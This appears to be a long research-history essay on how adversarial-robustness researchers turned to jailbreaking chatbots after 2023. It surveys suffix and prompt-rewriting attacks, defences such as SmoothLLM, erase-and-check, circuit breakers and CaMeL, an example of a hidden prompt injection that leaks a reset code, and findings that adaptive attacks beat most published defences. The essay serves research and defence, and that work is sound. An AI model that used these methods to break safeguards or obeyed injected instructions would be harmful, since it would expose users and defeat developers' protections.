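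Larger projects depend on whom a researcher knows or works for. By late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's cluster was taking new outside users only if they had a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The scheme is primarily for professors and applications are closed, according to the center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. Some universities have bought their own machines. Harvard's Kempner Institute added about 400 H100s, the successor to the A100, while Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster* lists 40, which researchers request through a faculty member. The US government also allocates time on public supercomputers through a national pilot programme. A University of Utah project on compressing language models received 20,000 hours, and the same round included projects on the safety and security of language models.

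Companies keep the parameters of their strongest commercial models private, so more computing power does not give universities access to them. Schmidt Sciences, a funder, observes in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models and that academics have too small a part in it. Outside researchers can still send prompts to the commercial models, or build a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers, but transfer works far less often on recent models than it did on GPT-3.5.

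## Who moved, and did other robustness groups make the same turn?

Andy Zou, the first author of the attack paper, is the newcomer most likely to have brought the idea of attacking chatbots to Carnegie Mellon. He came from the University of California, Berkeley, and knew more about language models than about certificates. His website lists six papers from 2021 and 2022, all written with Dan Hendrycks, a founder of the Center for AI Safety. One introduced a test of language models in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Another scored software agents on how morally they behaved in text adventure games. In April 2023, three months before the attack, Zou and his colleagues released a larger set of such games to test whether agents deceive people or seek power.

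In his profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, Andy Zou said that he was building tests for deceptive and power-seeking agents and that he "separately" worked on robustness. He therefore had a reason to care about chatbots that was unrelated to the history of image certificates.

### The certifiers who wrote the attack

Fredrikson's group kept studying certificates at first after Zou arrived. In January 2023 he joined that work as the second author of *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023). His co-authors Wang and Fredrikson also worked with him on the attack, but the other two, Kai Hu and Klas Leino, did not.

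Hu and colleagues also tried to certify image classifiers built on transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. Their main obstacle was self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate each part of its input to the others. There is no finite limit on how fast its output can change, so a Lipschitz certificate cannot cover it. They tried several replacements that do have a limit, but none performed nearly as well as their own design. This would have been a good technical reason not to try the same certificates on a chatbot, but the discussion appears in a version from October 2023, so they may have learned it after the attack.

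Wang had been at Carnegie Mellon much longer than Zou. The first lecture he attended there, by Anupam Datta on explaining what neural networks do, persuaded him to take a doctorate, which Datta and Fredrikson supervised. Wang finished his thesis, *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models* (Wang, 2023), in August, a month after the attack came out, and it is entirely about image classifiers.

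Wang's thesis begins with the question of whether a network's behaviour and values match human interests. For a classifier, Wang reduced this to the requirement that it give the answer a knowledgeable person would give. Robustness is part of that requirement, since a person would not mistake a slightly altered image of a frog for a truck. Wang could therefore see certified classifiers and chatbots that refuse harmful requests as two cases of the same problem.

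He also described a weakness that certificates do not fix. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label random noise as a cat, and may even certify that label if the noise lies far from the decision boundary. Wang proposed networks that give no label when a picture is unlike anything in their training data. A doctoral student is unlikely to replace years of work in the final month, so the thesis can't show what Wang most wanted to do next. But he doesn't seem to have given up on certificates when he wrote it.

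### Eric Wong and the University of Pennsylvania

Wong, who had developed the first certificates with Kolter, his former supervisor, published an automated attack on prompts five months before Kolter did. He had left Carnegie Mellon in 2020 for a postdoctoral position under Aleksander Mądry at MIT and became an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania in 2022.

His group's first paper on the subject was *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers looked for a few tokens that would change a model's output when added before an ordinary prompt. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion normally draws mountains when given "a picture of a mountain", but it consistently drew dogs when "turbo lhaff✓" was added in front.

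Maus and colleagues searched without gradients so that the method would also work on commercial models. Each token has an embedding of 768 numbers, so a string of four tokens has 3,072, the same as the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The program changed these numbers, replaced each embedding with the nearest real token, and submitted the resulting text. An image classifier scored the pictures generated from that text, and the program used the score to choose its next attempt. Because the program converted the numbers to text at every step, it never had to convert a finished set at the end.

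One of their two search methods was the Square Attack, which other researchers had designed for image classifiers. On its blog, DebugML, the group calls an adversarial prompt the "natural analogue" of the classic attack on a classifier. The group also reports that a string found on Stable Diffusion worked on DALL-E 2, a commercial image generator, and concludes that restricting access to a model is not enough to protect it.

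Wong's group had automated prompt attacks, and had seen one transfer to a commercial system, before the Carnegie Mellon paper. But it had not jailbroken anything, because its text experiments tried to make a model write more cheerfully or use the letter "q" more often, and no developer had trained a model to refuse such requests. There is little sign that Zou and his co-authors took their idea from Wong's group. They discuss several earlier automated searches in their introduction, but not the group's work.

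The Pennsylvania group took up jailbreaks in October 2023, when it released SmoothLLM, a defence against the Carnegie Mellon attack, and *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues), which introduced the PAIR method of rewriting requests. In this case, Carnegie Mellon probably influenced Pennsylvania, at least on the defence. The *JailbreakBench* comparison followed in 2024, with Wong and Alexander Robey among its twelve authors.

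But attacks remained a small part of Wong's work. The table counts the publications in Wong's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), plus one from dblp's *Eric Wong 0001* that the CV omits. It uses the year of publication, so PAIR and SmoothLLM appear under 2025.

| Year | Robustness of classifiers and similar models | Prompt attacks, jailbreaks and defences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
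| 2021–2022 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2025, to May | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only five of the 24 publications since 2023 concern prompt attacks or jailbreaks. Many of the others are about explaining what a model has done or finding its faults, subjects Wong had taken up with Mądry at MIT. His move to MIT shifted his research towards explanation. He also remained interested in guarantees, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded him $675,000 for work on certified explanations. Amazon had earlier awarded him $70,000, plus $50,000 of computing, for research on attacking prompts.

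### Certifiers who did not turn to attacks

Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld, Kolter's co-authors on randomized smoothing, had both stopped working on certificates well before anyone at Carnegie Mellon attacked a chatbot. By 2021, Cohen was studying how neural networks train. According to the Simons Foundation's *Jeremy Cohen*, he finished his doctorate in 2024 and joined the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, that August. ELLIIT's *Focus Period Lund 2026*, the programme for a research visit to Sweden, lists how networks train as his current subject.

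Rosenfeld published one more paper on certificates, in 2020. He, Kolter and two colleagues adapted smoothing to an attacker who changes the labels in a classifier's training data instead of the pictures it later classifies. His other papers listed in ML Anthology's bibliography *Rosenfeld, Elan* are mostly about unfamiliar data, cause and effect, and training. A 2023 paper offers "almost" provable limits on a classifier's errors when its data change, so he too kept some interest in guarantees. By 2026 he was publishing on language models, but his work was about how they learn.

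Leslie Rice worked with Wong and Kolter on adversarial training in 2020 and co-wrote the 2022 paper on smoothing with a diffusion model. That paper is the latest of the six that ML Anthology lists under *Rice, Leslie*.

In Fredrikson's group, Leino and the postdoctoral researcher Ravi Mangal kept working on certificates throughout 2023. Mangal led that October's defence of norm-ball certificates. In his *Research Statement*, he describes his field as the intersection of formal methods and machine learning. His projects include controllers with safety proofs for systems that use neural networks to perceive their surroundings.

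Huan Zhang was at Carnegie Mellon during the turn but kept working on neural network verification. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's page *Huan Zhang*, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon from January 2021 until July 2023, the month of the attack, and then became an assistant professor at Illinois. His team's program, α,β-CROWN, won an international competition in neural network verification every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Huan Zhang*. Engineers have used it to obtain guarantees in robotics and power systems. dblp lists another verification paper that he published with Kolter in 2025.

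But Zhang also co-wrote a paper on jailbreaking language models in 2024. Evidently neither he nor Kolter had to choose between attacks and proofs, since Kolter was still publishing on verification two years after the attack.

Most of these people chose to work on something else. Cohen and Rosenfeld moved to new subjects before chatbots were widely used, and Wong first moved to explanations. Dropping certificates and taking up jailbreaks were therefore separate decisions, often several years apart, and a reason for the first may not explain the second.

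### Robustness groups elsewhere

Mądry had as much reason as Kolter to take up attacks on language models, since his group had set the standard for adversarial training, but he chose a different course. In his slides *Robust ML*, which cite work from 2023, he credited researchers with "a lot of progress" on adversarial training, verification and smoothing, then asked whether this was the right way to approach robustness at all.

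He objected that nobody can write down exactly what a model should withstand. A norm ball leaves out changes in the weather, the time of day or the colour of a ship's hull, and a longer list would still leave something out. People use machine learning partly because they cannot specify the task. Mangal and colleagues accepted much the same point but concluded that researchers should certify the norm ball as a minimum, while Mądry wanted them to replace certification with monitoring and auditing.

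His group therefore built tools to trace a model's output back to its training data. In one example on the slides, a language model writes that Lionel Messi has won football's Ballon d'Or seven times, and the tool looks for the training texts that led to this sentence. Mądry's objections to certificates were more fundamental than small radii or slow computation, but they led him to study data rather than jailbreaks.

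Matthias Hein's group in Tübingen is a closer match for Carnegie Mellon. Hein published formal guarantees for classifiers in 2017, the same year as Wong and Kolter. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023), he and Christian Schlarmann attacked models that describe pictures. They changed each colour value by at most 1/255, an eighth of the limit in the frog example, and could still control the caption. They warned that someone could publish such a picture to send honest users to a malicious website. In this scenario, which is close to Kolter's worry about hidden instructions in web pages, the user is the victim instead of the attacker.

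Hein had also designed the Square Attack, a well-known attack on image classifiers, with Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion. All four went on to attack newer kinds of model or to measure such attacks, and Hein's three collaborators helped to write *JailbreakBench*.

Florian Tramèr followed a similar path. He co-authored the diffusion-model paper with Carlini, Rice and Kolter, and then co-authored *JailbreakBench*. At the University of Maryland, Tom Goldstein had helped to prove the 2020 limit on smoothing against ℓ∞ attackers. In February 2023, the same month as the Pennsylvania paper, his group released PEZ, a gradient-based search for prompts. The group meant it mainly to find useful prompts for image generators, and it failed completely when Zou and colleagues tried it as a jailbreak on their strictest test. Still, Goldstein's group, which also had a background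 in robustness, had begun to search for prompts automatically before Carnegie Mellon published anything on the subject.

There is less evidence about Bo Li's group at Illinois. Li published several certification methods in 2022, one of them with Zhang and Kolter. By 2024 one of her students, Andy Zhou, listed his interests on his web page as trustworthy machine learning, AI safety and language-model agents. That fits the pattern, but one student's page can't establish what the whole group was doing.

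These groups are not fully independent. Wong trained under both Kolter and Mądry, and Carlini and Tramèr had each written papers with Kolter, so counting every group as separate evidence would exaggerate how widespread the turn was. The groups in Tübingen and Maryland had weaker ties to Carnegie Mellon, but they also took up generative models in 2023, without Zou's arrival or Kolter's history with companies that ignored his methods. Something that affected the whole field must have drawn them in.

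That rules out a purely local explanation for the change of subject, but several wider ones remain. ChatGPT, powerful image generators and downloadable models had all become available within about a year, and every group could see that hardly anyone used certificates. However, certificates had been little used for years, and the people who stopped working on them earlier had moved to various other subjects. The new models better explain why so many robustness researchers took up the same subject at the same time.

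### Did people bring the turn with them?

A move could have caused the turn at Carnegie Mellon only if it happened before the turn. The table compares the date of each person's move with the date of their earliest listed paper that attacks a chatbot or an image generator.

| Person | Move | Earliest listed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Wong | Carnegie Mellon to MIT, 2020; to Pennsylvania, 2022 | February 2023 |
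| Andy Zou | Berkeley to Carnegie Mellon, by January 2023 | July 2023 |
| Zifan Wang | Carnegie Mellon to the Center for AI Safety, by July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Huan Zhang | Carnegie Mellon to Illinois, August 2023 | 2024 |
| Alexander Robey | Pennsylvania to Carnegie Mellon, September 2024 | October 2023 |
| Jeremy Cohen | Carnegie Mellon to the Flatiron Institute, August 2024 | None |

Only Zou's move is a plausible cause of the turn. He arrived before the attack, was first author of the paper on it, and already cared about the safety of language models. He may have been the reason that this group, out of several with the right skills, produced the jailbreak that drew wide attention. But Kolter and Fredrikson had to accept him as a student and agree to the project. Kolter says he was already concerned in 2022 that too few people were working on AI safety, so Zou's arrival could just as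 easily be a result of that concern as a cause of the turn.

Wang's move to the Center for AI Safety is harder to interpret. It connected the project to an organisation with a computing cluster and an interest in chatbots, and Wang proposed trying the attack on ChatGPT. But he had learned to attack and certify networks in Fredrikson's group and was still finishing his thesis there. The Center probably helped the project, but nothing suggests that it supplied the idea.

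Robey moved to Carnegie Mellon too late to have caused the turn to attacking language models. As a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, he had worked on estimating Lipschitz constants in 2019 and on certified robustness to real-world changes in data, then helped write PAIR and SmoothLLM. In March 2024, while still at Pennsylvania, he and Kolter co-wrote a paper on automated prompt-writing for image generators. That September, according to his CV, he became a postdoctoral researcher under Kolter and a consultant to Gray Swan, with Fredrikson as his contact there. Researchers at the two universities had already been working on the same problem for about a year, and his move strengthened a connection their papers had created.

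Wang later continued this work in industry at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers. On his website, he describes his work there as attacking both the most advanced models and the systems meant to supervise them. He also kept collaborating with his former supervisor, Fredrikson. The dblp bibliography page *Zifan Wang 0001* lists a 2025 paper by Wang, Fredrikson and others on an attack that biases a language model's answers without looking suspicious to the user.

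## Did the researchers give up on guarantees?

Kolter and Fredrikson remained interested in guarantees after the July 2023 attack, but the main defences from their circle over the next two years came without proofs. Wong, at Pennsylvania, tried to extend proofs to chatbots within three months of the attack, and researchers at Harvard and Maryland had done so a month earlier. They all had to decide what a proof could cover without a norm ball to limit how far an attacker could change the input.

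The standard for image certificates can also apply to text. A defence should be called "certified" if somebody has proved a statement about every input in a stated set, without assuming anything about how an attacker will choose among them.

### Voting over misspelled prompts

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas wrote that a defence should stop jailbreaks "both empirically and provably". They had noticed that suffixes from the Carnegie Mellon attack are fragile. Changing a small share of a suffix's characters at random often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten. Their defence exploits this in four steps:

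1. The program makes several copies of the user's prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. It changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random. It cannot tell where a suffix begins, so it alters the whole prompt.
3. The chatbot answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks.
4. The program takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the winning side.

This is randomized smoothing with typing errors instead of noise. Wong and two colleagues had worked on a similar method in July 2023, the month of the attack, dropping random parts of an input to prove that explanations of a model's answers were stable.

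To calculate how well the vote works, the four researchers assumed that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of its suffix have changed, and succeeds otherwise. Their attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, with 95 of them in the suffix. If the program changes a tenth of the prompt, or 16 characters, about nine of the changes fall in the suffix on average. Suppose k is 8. A single copy then gets a safe answer about 78% of the time. With five copies, the vote is safe if at least three of the answers are, and the chance of that is

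10 × 0.78³ × 0.22² + 5 × 0.78⁴ × 0.22 + 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.93.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five safe answers. Ten copies raise the figure to 99%. But a vote makes the more likely result even more likely. If each copy had only a 40% chance of a safe answer, a vote over five copies would lower that chance to 32%.

The 99% depends entirely on the assumption about k, whereas the guarantee for image smoothing holds for any attack within the radius. The calculation for chatbots applies only to attacks of known fragility, and an attacker can look for a less fragile one. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary English, produces prompts that still work fairly well when they contain typing errors. On Vicuna, *SmoothLLM* cut the suffix attack's success rate from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. The defence also made models less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of the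 characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) checked the assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* by changing more and more characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success fell quickly but never reached zero. For one kind of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

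which leaves 1.3% of attacks working however many characters change. They therefore assumed only that an attack succeeds at most a fraction ε of the time after k or more changes. In their example ε is 5% and k is 6, and ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of a safe answer. This is more realistic, but ε comes from tests on existing attacks, and PAIR would need a larger k than the suffix attack. If someone has to measure a guarantee afresh for each new attack, it is not a certificate in the sense that image researchers used.

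In their follow-up, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), Robey, Wong and their co-authors replaced the typing errors with changes that keep a prompt's meaning. They relied on experiments alone, reporting a better balance between safety and usefulness, and did not list a new guarantee among their contributions.

### Erasing the attack

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids assumptions about the attack. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a program that sorts prompts into harmful and safe. A suffix can fool such a filter, so erase-and-check runs the filter again with the last token of the prompt removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

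The proof is short. If an attacker adds no more than d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check also flags the attacked version. This guarantee covers every possible suffix of up to d tokens, so the method's certified accuracy is at least the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which researchers can measure without running any attacks. That accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test requests.

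The proof is easier than one for images because it only has to cover harmful requests made to look safe. Hardly anyone would want a safe request to look harmful. But ordinary users still get false alarms. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a process in Linux?" leaves "How do I kill a", which a filter might well flag. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, and their method then accepted about 98% of safe prompts. With Llama 2, it accepted about 97%.

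How much computing the filter needs depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The table shows how many versions the filter must check for a prompt of n = 50 tokens, of which up to d = 20 may be the attacker's.

| Where the attacker's tokens may be | Growth in the number of versions | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | in proportion to d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | in proportion to n × d | 811 |
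| Scattered anywhere | in proportion to n^d | about 114 trillion |

In the scattered case, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens, 4.59 seconds to cover four and 28 seconds to cover six, all on one data-center chip. The researchers also built faster versions, one of which checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It still caught more than 90% of attacked requests, but it has no guarantee because it may skip the one shortened prompt with all the added tokens removed.

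### What could a proof be about?

Both methods rely on another program to define "harmful". An image certificate doesn't need such a definition, because it only proves that a label stays the same. Nobody has a formula for whether an answer would help a criminal. *SmoothLLM* assumes a function that returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else, but acknowledges that the decision is often subjective.

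Their own experiments show how this can go wrong. When they changed 20% of the characters, the chatbot sometimes replied that the question made no sense. The reply contained none of the stock refusal phrases their judge checked for, so the judge counted it as a jailbreak. Erase-and-check has a similar weakness, because its proof covers only harmful requests that the filter recognizes in their plain form.

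The unlimited range of inputs is just as serious an obstacle. To prove anything, researchers have had to limit the inputs again, for example to 20 added tokens. This limit is harder to justify than the norm ball was, because a harmful request is still harmful when the attacker adds a 21st token.

### Defences without proofs

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan, Kolter, Fredrikson and their colleagues tried to avoid having to defend against every possible input by working on the model's answers instead. They reasoned that a model's internal activity while it writes bomb-making instructions should not depend on which jailbreak prompted them. If training can disrupt that activity, developers don't need to anticipate the jailbreak.

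The training uses one set of harmful texts and one set of ordinary texts. It compares the model's internal activity h with the activity h₀ of the original model on the same text, and it minimizes a weighted sum of two penalties:

- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h, h₀))
- on ordinary text, ‖h − h₀‖

The cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first penalty therefore pushes the model's activity on harmful text away from its original direction, and the model then tends to produce incoherent text instead of finishing the answer. The second penalty keeps the model's behaviour on everything else close to what it was. Models that already refuse harmful requests rarely produce the activity that the training is meant to disrupt, so the researchers deleted the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers.

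They tested Llama-3-8B on harmful requests with no attack and under nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers reduced its average rate of compliance from 38.1% to 3.8%, and that of a Mistral model from 76.7% to 9.8%. Another Mistral model, adversarially trained against the suffix attack, averaged 31.7%. Under that attack, it complied slightly less often than the Mistral model with circuit breakers, at 7.8% compared with 11.2%, but it complied much more often under most of the others. Adversarial training also lowered Mistral's score for conversation quality from 7.60 to 6.00, while circuit breakers lowered it only to 7.53.

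These results counter the old complaint that making a model robust makes it much worse, although Llama's refusal rate on ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. They do not guarantee robustness. A month later, Schwinn (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the robustness claims might be too high. Zou, Phan and colleagues had limited their claims to harmful content and single-turn conversations. They noted that the method would not protect an ordinary image classifier, because no label is harmful in itself.

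In October 2024, Kolter reported improvements in the "practical robustness" of language models. This is a lower standard than a proof, because a defence can meet it by surviving a long series of determined attackers. But his aim had not become much more modest. In the abstract for his 2025 keynote, he wrote that developers must be able to "strictly enforce" the policies they choose.

The 2023 attack paper had called for an alternative to repairing models after the fact, and Kolter, Zou and Robey also worked on that. In *Safety Pretraining*, they and Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the text from which a model first learns language. They scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and had another model rewrite the moderately harmful parts with explanations and context. They turned the worst parts into conversations in which someone refuses a request and lessons about why such requests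 are wrong.

They also inserted a warning marker throughout the harmful text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search program follows several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers trained small models with 1.7 billion parameters in this way and then gave them ordinary safety training. At that point nearly all the models, including those trained on unaltered web text, refused harmful requests. The differences appeared after further training on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken refusals.

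| Text used for the first stage of training | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and the guided search | 8.4% |

The second row is the most surprising, because removing harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen such text does not learn how to respond to it. Adding the marker only during later training left the rate at about 30%, which supports their view that the first stage of training matters.

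The tests they describe used harmful requests from standard collections, so the figures mainly measure how well refusals survive retraining. A model could score well on these tests and still comply when a request includes a suffix designed to break it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), from another team, supports the broader idea that changing the first stage of training complements later safety training, but neither team offers a proof.

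### Certified checks on reasoning

Wong's group stayed closer to the older kind of guarantee but applied it to a different problem. A model might miscopy 2/5 as 3/5 and then do the rest of the algebra correctly. Each later step follows from the one before, but the answer is wrong. A program that reads the whole chain of steps at once may accept the later ones because they are consistent with the mistake.

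In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, You, Xue and colleagues (2025) judge each step of a model's reasoning using only earlier steps that have passed a check. A second language model estimates the probability that the accepted steps support the next one. If it gives a step 0.7, the program keeps that step as a premise in about 70% of its runs. Each step's final score is the average of its estimated probabilities over all the runs.

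The guarantee concerns how many runs are enough. For a chain of m steps, the program needs

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs to bring every score within ε of its true average, with a chance of at most δ that any score falls outside. For ten steps, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs.

The "true average" is the average score the second model would give over endless runs. If that model is a poor judge of algebra, the program can certify a high score for a bad step. On long artificial chains with errors carried over from earlier steps, the method scored 90.3% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. On PRMBench, a more varied collection, it scored 64.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the second model, about the same as the 64.3% from asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole chain.

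The word "certified" fairly describes the accuracy of the scores, just as Cohen and colleagues could certify an estimate of a vote share. But this method does not certify robustness, because it involves no attacker or set of altered inputs. The University of Pennsylvania lists another paper from Wong's group in 2025 on guarantees for explanations of a model's answers, the subject he had worked on in July 2023.

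### Guarantees for the system around the model

The most convincing proofs about attacks on language models hold even if the model fails to resist the attack. Carlini and Tramèr helped design CaMeL, a 2025 system for AI agents. Its designers accepted that hidden instructions might fool a language model, and they limited what could happen afterwards.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email and send the summary to a colleague. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the email but cannot use any tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also labels each piece of data by its origin and checks the labels before every action. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that forwards the user's inbox to a stranger.

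*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. But CaMeL's security has not yet been fully proven. It writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some Python features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

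Two successors extend the approach to cases the original did not handle well. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with groups of agents, where an instruction hidden in one agent's data can spread to the others. *SPA* (2026) deals with assistants that keep data between requests, where hidden text read one day could cause harm later. It keeps the labels attached to saved data and makes a complete, fixed plan before any tool runs.

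In November 2026, Dongol, at the University of Surrey, published proofs for agents of this kind in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. Dongol compared each agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys anything it reads from strangers. This comparison made it unnecessary to define harm. An agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not also learn from the twin.

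Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing new from a hidden instruction to "send your calendar", because an honest request for a meeting would have produced the same reply. The attacker does gain something from a hidden instruction to include her password reset code, because the assistant would never send the code in reply to an honest request.

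Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is secure, whatever its plan, if the system permanently removes every tool a hidden instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If the agent reads an email and only afterwards locks its sending tool, a hidden instruction can act in between. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step, and also proved or disproved security for 25 small example agents. The whole development is about 31,600 lines long.

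This is more fully certified than any of the defences for chatbots. The theorem allows for a model that obeys whatever instructions it reads, so it covers hidden text of any length and wording, which erase-and-check could not do. It requires that each hidden instruction trigger at most one action, that the model obey on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker not see the exact timing of messages, though the attacker may see their content and order.

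The protection also limits what an agent can do. An assistant that loses its email tool after reading an email cannot reply to it, and a system that blocks every action would count as perfectly secure. The theorem covers only leaks, so it does not rule out a hidden instruction making an agent delete files. It also does not cover agents that choose each action as they go, because they have no fixed plan for a twin to follow. For those agents, Kolter's June 2026 judgment that provable protection was probably not close still stands.

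## Has the turn produced progress?

Nicholas Carlini helped write the July 2023 attack and has since become one of the strongest critics of the research that followed. He and three colleagues posted *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in February 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. They warn that another decade of work on attacks and defences may produce nothing of value. Kolter and Fredrikson can reply that the attacks revealed a weakness in products people use, and that AI companies now test for it before they release a model.

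### The critics' case

The 2023 attack paper called the threat model for chatbots more clear-cut than earlier ones. Rando and colleagues object that nobody can formally define a harmful answer or say which inputs should count as attacks. If a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the test has revealed no new weakness. The norm ball had gaps, but it gave researchers the same attacker to test against. Without such a limit, they struggle to compare defences.

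The critics see the same loss of precision in other parts of the field. Unlearning, for example, once meant removing the influence of a single training example. A method succeeded if the model behaved as though it had never been trained on that example, and some methods achieved this exactly. Now researchers try to remove all dangerous knowledge of biological weapons while keeping the model's knowledge of virology, and nobody can define the boundary between the two exactly.

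Testing has become harder too. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, because anyone who can compute the gradients to train a model can also use them to attack it. He thought nobody in the world could do the same for a language model. Even with such good tests, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under a standard set of attacks rose steadily only until 2020 and then levelled off. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 90% by 2024.

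Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They point out that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage and a certificate gives an upper bound. Wong and Kolter had brought these bounds close together for handwritten digits. For chatbots, certificates are mostly unavailable and automated attacks are weak, so the worst case could be almost anything.

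Researchers have also lost a useful check on their experiments. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with another image, so if that attacker fails, the test must contain a mistake. Automated attacks on chatbots often fail even without a limit, so researchers can no longer tell from a failure whether the model is robust or the test is bad.

### Would smaller problems help?

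Both groups of critics recommend working on small, well-defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if it obtains the key, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Researchers also know that a successful input exists. Carlini and his colleagues had used the same principle in their puzzles of June 2023.

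Gleave (2024), who leads the non-profit FAR.AI, gave an example of what such work can achieve in his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. His team attacked language models that only sorted text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, so each answer was clearly right or wrong. Increasing the number of parameters nearly a thousandfold reduced the attack's success rate on spam from around 90% to 10%, but made little difference on some other tasks. Adversarial training gave more predictable results. Doubling the computation used for it roughly doubled the computation an attacker needed, but the defender started out needing orders of magnitude more than the attacker.

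The usual objection is that small problems can distract researchers from real ones. Schwinn and colleagues raise it themselves, noting that people found they could jailbreak most leading models by rephrasing a request in the past tense, a weakness automated attacks had missed. Rando and colleagues also consider the view that the field has become harder because it is finally tackling real security problems. They accept such work when the danger is clear and immediate, but want researchers to say whether a paper aims to expose a practical danger or advance scientific understanding.

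The history of robustness certificates supports both sides. Working on a precise problem let researchers measure real gains, but hardly anyone used the resulting classifiers. Studying small problems would probably make research on chatbots more reliable, but that alone would not make it useful.

### How twelve defences fared

The critics' best evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Adaptive attacks with plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

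| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | more than 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, more than 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks for tampering | 2 | more than 80% for one, up to 95% for the other |

The figures come from different tests, so they don't show which kind of defence is best. Circuit breakers, the defence that Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and their colleagues published in 2024, was among the twelve, and the attack on it succeeded every time. Its designers had hoped it would stop even unanticipated attacks, and this result is strong evidence that it does not.

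Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient automated judges can't explain the results. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of cases, one automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every case. With image classifiers, by contrast, a simple program could find weaknesses better than any person.

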